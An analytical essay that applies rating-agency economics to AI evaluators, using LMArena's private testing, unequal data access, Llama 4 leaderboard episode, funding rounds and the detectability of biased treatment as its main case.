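In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) built a formal model of when reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest. Reputation is enough only if a large enough part of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products, the securities whose ratings it is most tempted to inflate. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it inflates their ratings every time. A good reputation can therefore make matters worse, presumably because people who trust an agency are slow to suspect it. Mathis and colleagues add that, over the eight years before their paper, the three main agencies gave AAA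 ratings to a growing proportion of subprime mortgage securities.

Applied to AI, the model implies that an evaluator would not become much stricter by taking equal fees from five labs, because all five want good scores. The labs' interests diverge over refusals, however. If one lab wants a rival shut out, the rival and perhaps the other three labs want the opposite, and the evaluator risks losing their fees if it refuses the rival. Spreading income among several labs therefore protects much better against refusals than against leniency, and the danger to rivals is somewhat smaller than the rating agencies' failures suggest.

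Not all economists accept that reputation failed. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley argue that reputation makes ratings reflect sound assessments in equilibrium, whoever pays. They accept that some distortion remains because a borrower that buys a rating doesn't have to disclose it. A borrower can get ratings from several agencies and publish only the best one. Some labs did something similar on LMArena.

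The restraint can also weaken or strengthen over time. In Bar-Isaac and Shapiro's *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, the value of a good reputation depends on factors including fees, expectations about the future and competition for analysts. All three have changed quickly for AI evaluators, whose staff can find well-paid jobs at the labs they test. An evaluator's good record from before these changes is therefore only a rough guide to how it will behave now.

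### Private tests on LMArena

Outsiders have probably measured how LMArena (now called Arena) treats different developers more thoroughly than they have for any other AI evaluator. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from January 2024 to April 2025 on 243 models from 42 developers. The paper counts about 2 million contests, though Live Science reported 2.8 million. Several of its authors work for Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model to users less often than closed models. Others work at universities and non-profits.

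To find unreleased models, they recorded about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025, including the anonymous models' answers about their own identity. They found 10 private models from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate ranking for models that handle images. Developers could see the private results and release only the version that had done best.

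How much this raises a score is disputed. Arena estimates a strength π for each model, such that model i beats model j with probability

π_i / (π_i + π_j),

and turns the strengths into scores on the Elo scale used in chess. Suppose a lab's variants have scores that vary at random around the same average, with a standard deviation of σ. The best of 10 will beat the average by about 1.5σ, the best of 20 by 1.9σ and the best of 50 by 2.2σ. The gain therefore depends mostly on σ. Singh and colleagues give two different figures from their simulations, and Arena has published a third.

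| Estimate | Variants | Gain in points | Implied σ | Share of votes won against an average variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, first figure | 10 | About 100 | 65 | 64% |
| Singh and colleagues, second figure | 20 | About 50 | 27 | 57% |
| Arena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 | 5 | 52% |

Arena objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary, and the difference between the first two rows supports this objection. Singh and colleagues also ran a small test with real models. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab that can discard the lower score still benefits from noise,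 at least until new votes come in.

Luck is probably the smaller part of the advantage. A lab that tests 27 variants also learns which style voters prefer and collects the prompts that people type. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In January, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

Besides private tests, some developers got more data because Arena chose how often to show each model. On their busiest days, a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. Arena also retired open models slightly more often than closed ones, and developers got no more data from a model once it was retired. Singh and colleagues estimate that 41 fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data between them, while Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together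 received 62.8%, 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit labs.

To test whether Arena's data was useful, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. On Arena-Hard, a test that Arena built from its users' prompts, the version with no Arena data beat a Llama model 23.5% of the time. The version with 30% Arena data won 42.7% of the time, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the data had improved the model's appeal to Arena's users more than its overall ability. Arena pointed out that Arena-Hard has only 500 prompts and uses another AI model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. At least some of it probably would, since Arena-Hard's results correlate at 98.6% with the main ranking.

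### Unequal access without an owner

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity to test, and that large labs submitted more because they built more. It also said that in early 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, two to three times as many as it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. It said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

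Singh and colleagues say they learned only by asking Arena that a developer could test several variants at once, and that Cohere had submitted no private variants before their experiments. Their account and Arena's can both be largely true, because a rule that lets everyone test dozens of variants mainly helps the few labs that know about it and can afford to train that many.

No developer controlled Arena, and it had not yet announced its first venture funding when Singh and colleagues collected their data. It had no commercial product until September 2025. Developers still got unequal access, because of ordinary decisions about capacity and what users would enjoy. So if an evaluator partly owned by a lab treated that lab better, the ownership would not necessarily be the reason. To find out, one would have to compare it with evaluators that labs don't own, or look at how it behaved before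 the investment, as Kedia and colleagues did with Moody's.

Arena was willing to embarrass one of the labs that had used it most. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 came second in Arena's ranking, but the public version behaved differently. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests, said that the experimental version appeared optimised for human approval, and changed its policies, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users had already noticed the difference, so silence would have damaged Arena's credibility.

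Singh and colleagues criticized Arena and recommended five changes. Arena then made further changes, and its policy as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts some of the five.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score, with no retractions | Developers get private results and can withdraw an unreleased model; Arena can't halt the test of a public one |
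| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | No stated cap beyond what Arena's systems can handle |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for the ranking's integrity and users' experience |
| List all retired models | A public list |

Arena has also started to mark scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after a release, which should remove most of the benefit of luck. It logs changes to its methods, and a developer that lists a model before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same one. These changes make the ranking more accurate and open, but they protect smaller developers less than they protect readers, because Arena still gives developers the conversations from private tests to help them improve their models, and a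 developer that tests more variants can still learn more from those conversations.

Criticism of Arena has continued even though some of the practices that prompted it have ended. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper from October 2026, cites Singh and colleagues' findings as a reason to distrust rankings based on votes. The paper offers no new measurements, so it is evidence about Arena's reputation among researchers, not about Arena's recent conduct.

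### What the criticism cost Arena

Arena's finances show no sign that it lost business over the affair. In May 2025, weeks after the paper appeared, it raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, according to Verdict's *Chatbot Arena secures $100m to enhance AI platform*. LMArena (2026) announced another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs it worked with. By June, its paid evaluations were earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

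Nobody knows what Arena would have been worth without the criticism, so its growth doesn't show that an evaluator can treat developers unequally without consequences. The criticism could, for example, have reduced Arena's January valuation by a fifth, from about $2.1 billion, and the valuation would still have nearly tripled since May. Demand for evaluation was growing so fast that it could have hidden even a large loss. Investors may also have believed Arena's reply, or decided that its new rules had fixed the problem. If the new rules reassured them, then concern for its reputation led Arena to change, and the growth that followed was partly a reward for changing.

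Who the customers are matters more. The labs that Arena named in January were among those that had received the most data, so they had no reason to leave. The developers who lost out were mostly academic groups and makers of open models, who were never likely to buy much from Arena. An evaluator's reputation protects a developer only if that developer, or someone who cares how the evaluator treats it, brings in money, so it protects a large lab such as Google but not a university team. Scale's biggest customer decided to leave within days of Meta's investment because its own secrets seemed to be at risk, which is a much stronger motive than sympathy for a smaller competitor.

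Arena has not named any frontier developer as an investor. The University of California's investment office co-led the first round with Andreessen Horowitz and the second with Felicis. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the third, and the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell joined it, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). But venture funds that back evaluators often back labs too. Lightspeed, for instance, led a $3.5 billion funding round for Anthropic in March 2025.

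Such a fund is in almost the same position as Berkshire at Moody's, since it owns part of the rater and part of a company the rater judges. If the Moody's results carried over, we would expect Arena to be slightly generous to Anthropic without anyone asking. There is no sign of this so far. IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元* reports that in Arena's preliminary ranking of how well models follow users' intentions, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. But one ranking couldn't reveal a bias as small as Moody's, and Anthropic's models might have deserved to rank even lower.

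### Whether people can see a refusal

Reputation restrains an evaluator only if people can see what it does, and in 2026 AI evaluators meet this condition least well. Kedia and colleagues needed thousands of bonds, and other agencies' ratings of the same bonds, to detect favouritism of half a notch. Singh and colleagues had to record contests on Arena for three months and enter models of their own. Arena was still easier to study than a firm that tests models confidentially, because anyone can visit its website and it publishes part of its data. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath stayed hidden until after the benchmark's launch, even though the evaluator wanted to disclose it.

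Small delays would be particularly hard to prove. Suppose an evaluator makes its investor's rivals wait five days longer on average for a test, and that waiting times for any lab vary with a standard deviation of 10 days. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 63 tests of the investor's models and 63 of a rival's. If each lab releases a model every two months, that would take more than ten years. Pooling data from four rivals would reduce this to about six and a half years. Delays would be much quicker to detect if the evaluator published its testing queue, because the queue would show directly whether a lab had been tested out of turn.

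Outright refusals are easier to expose, but only if the rival complains. Cohere's researchers complained about Arena, but their company has its own models and money, and they had outside colleagues to share the work and the blame.

### Alternatives and sources of income

Reputation also restrains evaluators only if customers can switch to another one, and in specialised fields such as biological weapons testing they mostly can't. Even a public ranking can be hard to leave, since a lab that withdrew from Arena would lose its place in the ranking while Arena remained influential.

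Regulation can further weaken reputation as a restraint. The legal scholar Partnoy, as summarised by Kedia and colleagues, argued that Moody's and S&P prospered because financial rules required their ratings, not because the ratings were accurate. New agencies struggled to win the same official recognition. The British firm IBCA reportedly spent from 1988 to 1997 trying to get full recognition. If only two or three firms qualify to do the audits that Illinois will require, they could keep their customers even after losing people's trust.

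As Kedia and colleagues recount, Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of ratings from Moody's and S&P fell as competition increased, with Fitch, the third agency, taking more of the market. A borrower with more agencies to choose from can look for the most generous one, and labs could do the same. But a lab that one evaluator has turned away is better off with four others to ask. Governments that license more evaluators would therefore reduce the danger of refusals but increase the danger of lenient scoring, unless someone other than the lab chose the evaluator.

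Evaluators' sources of income put them in a better position. METR takes no money from labs, Epoch AI relies mainly on grants, and Arena and Vals AI each sell to several competing labs. None of the four is known to get most of its revenue from one lab, so each would probably lose more by shutting out a major rival than one lab's routine fees could replace. Arena is the least certain case because it doesn't publish how much each lab pays, and it could depend heavily on one very large customer despite selling to several.

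Small firms that send staff into labs are more dependent on individual clients. If an evaluator with 10 people sent six of them to one lab for four months, the job would take up 24 of its 120 staff-months for the year. If its fees were proportional to staff time, that lab would provide 20% of its income, which is above the fee limits used in other industries. A second job of the same size at that lab in the same year would raise the share to 40%.
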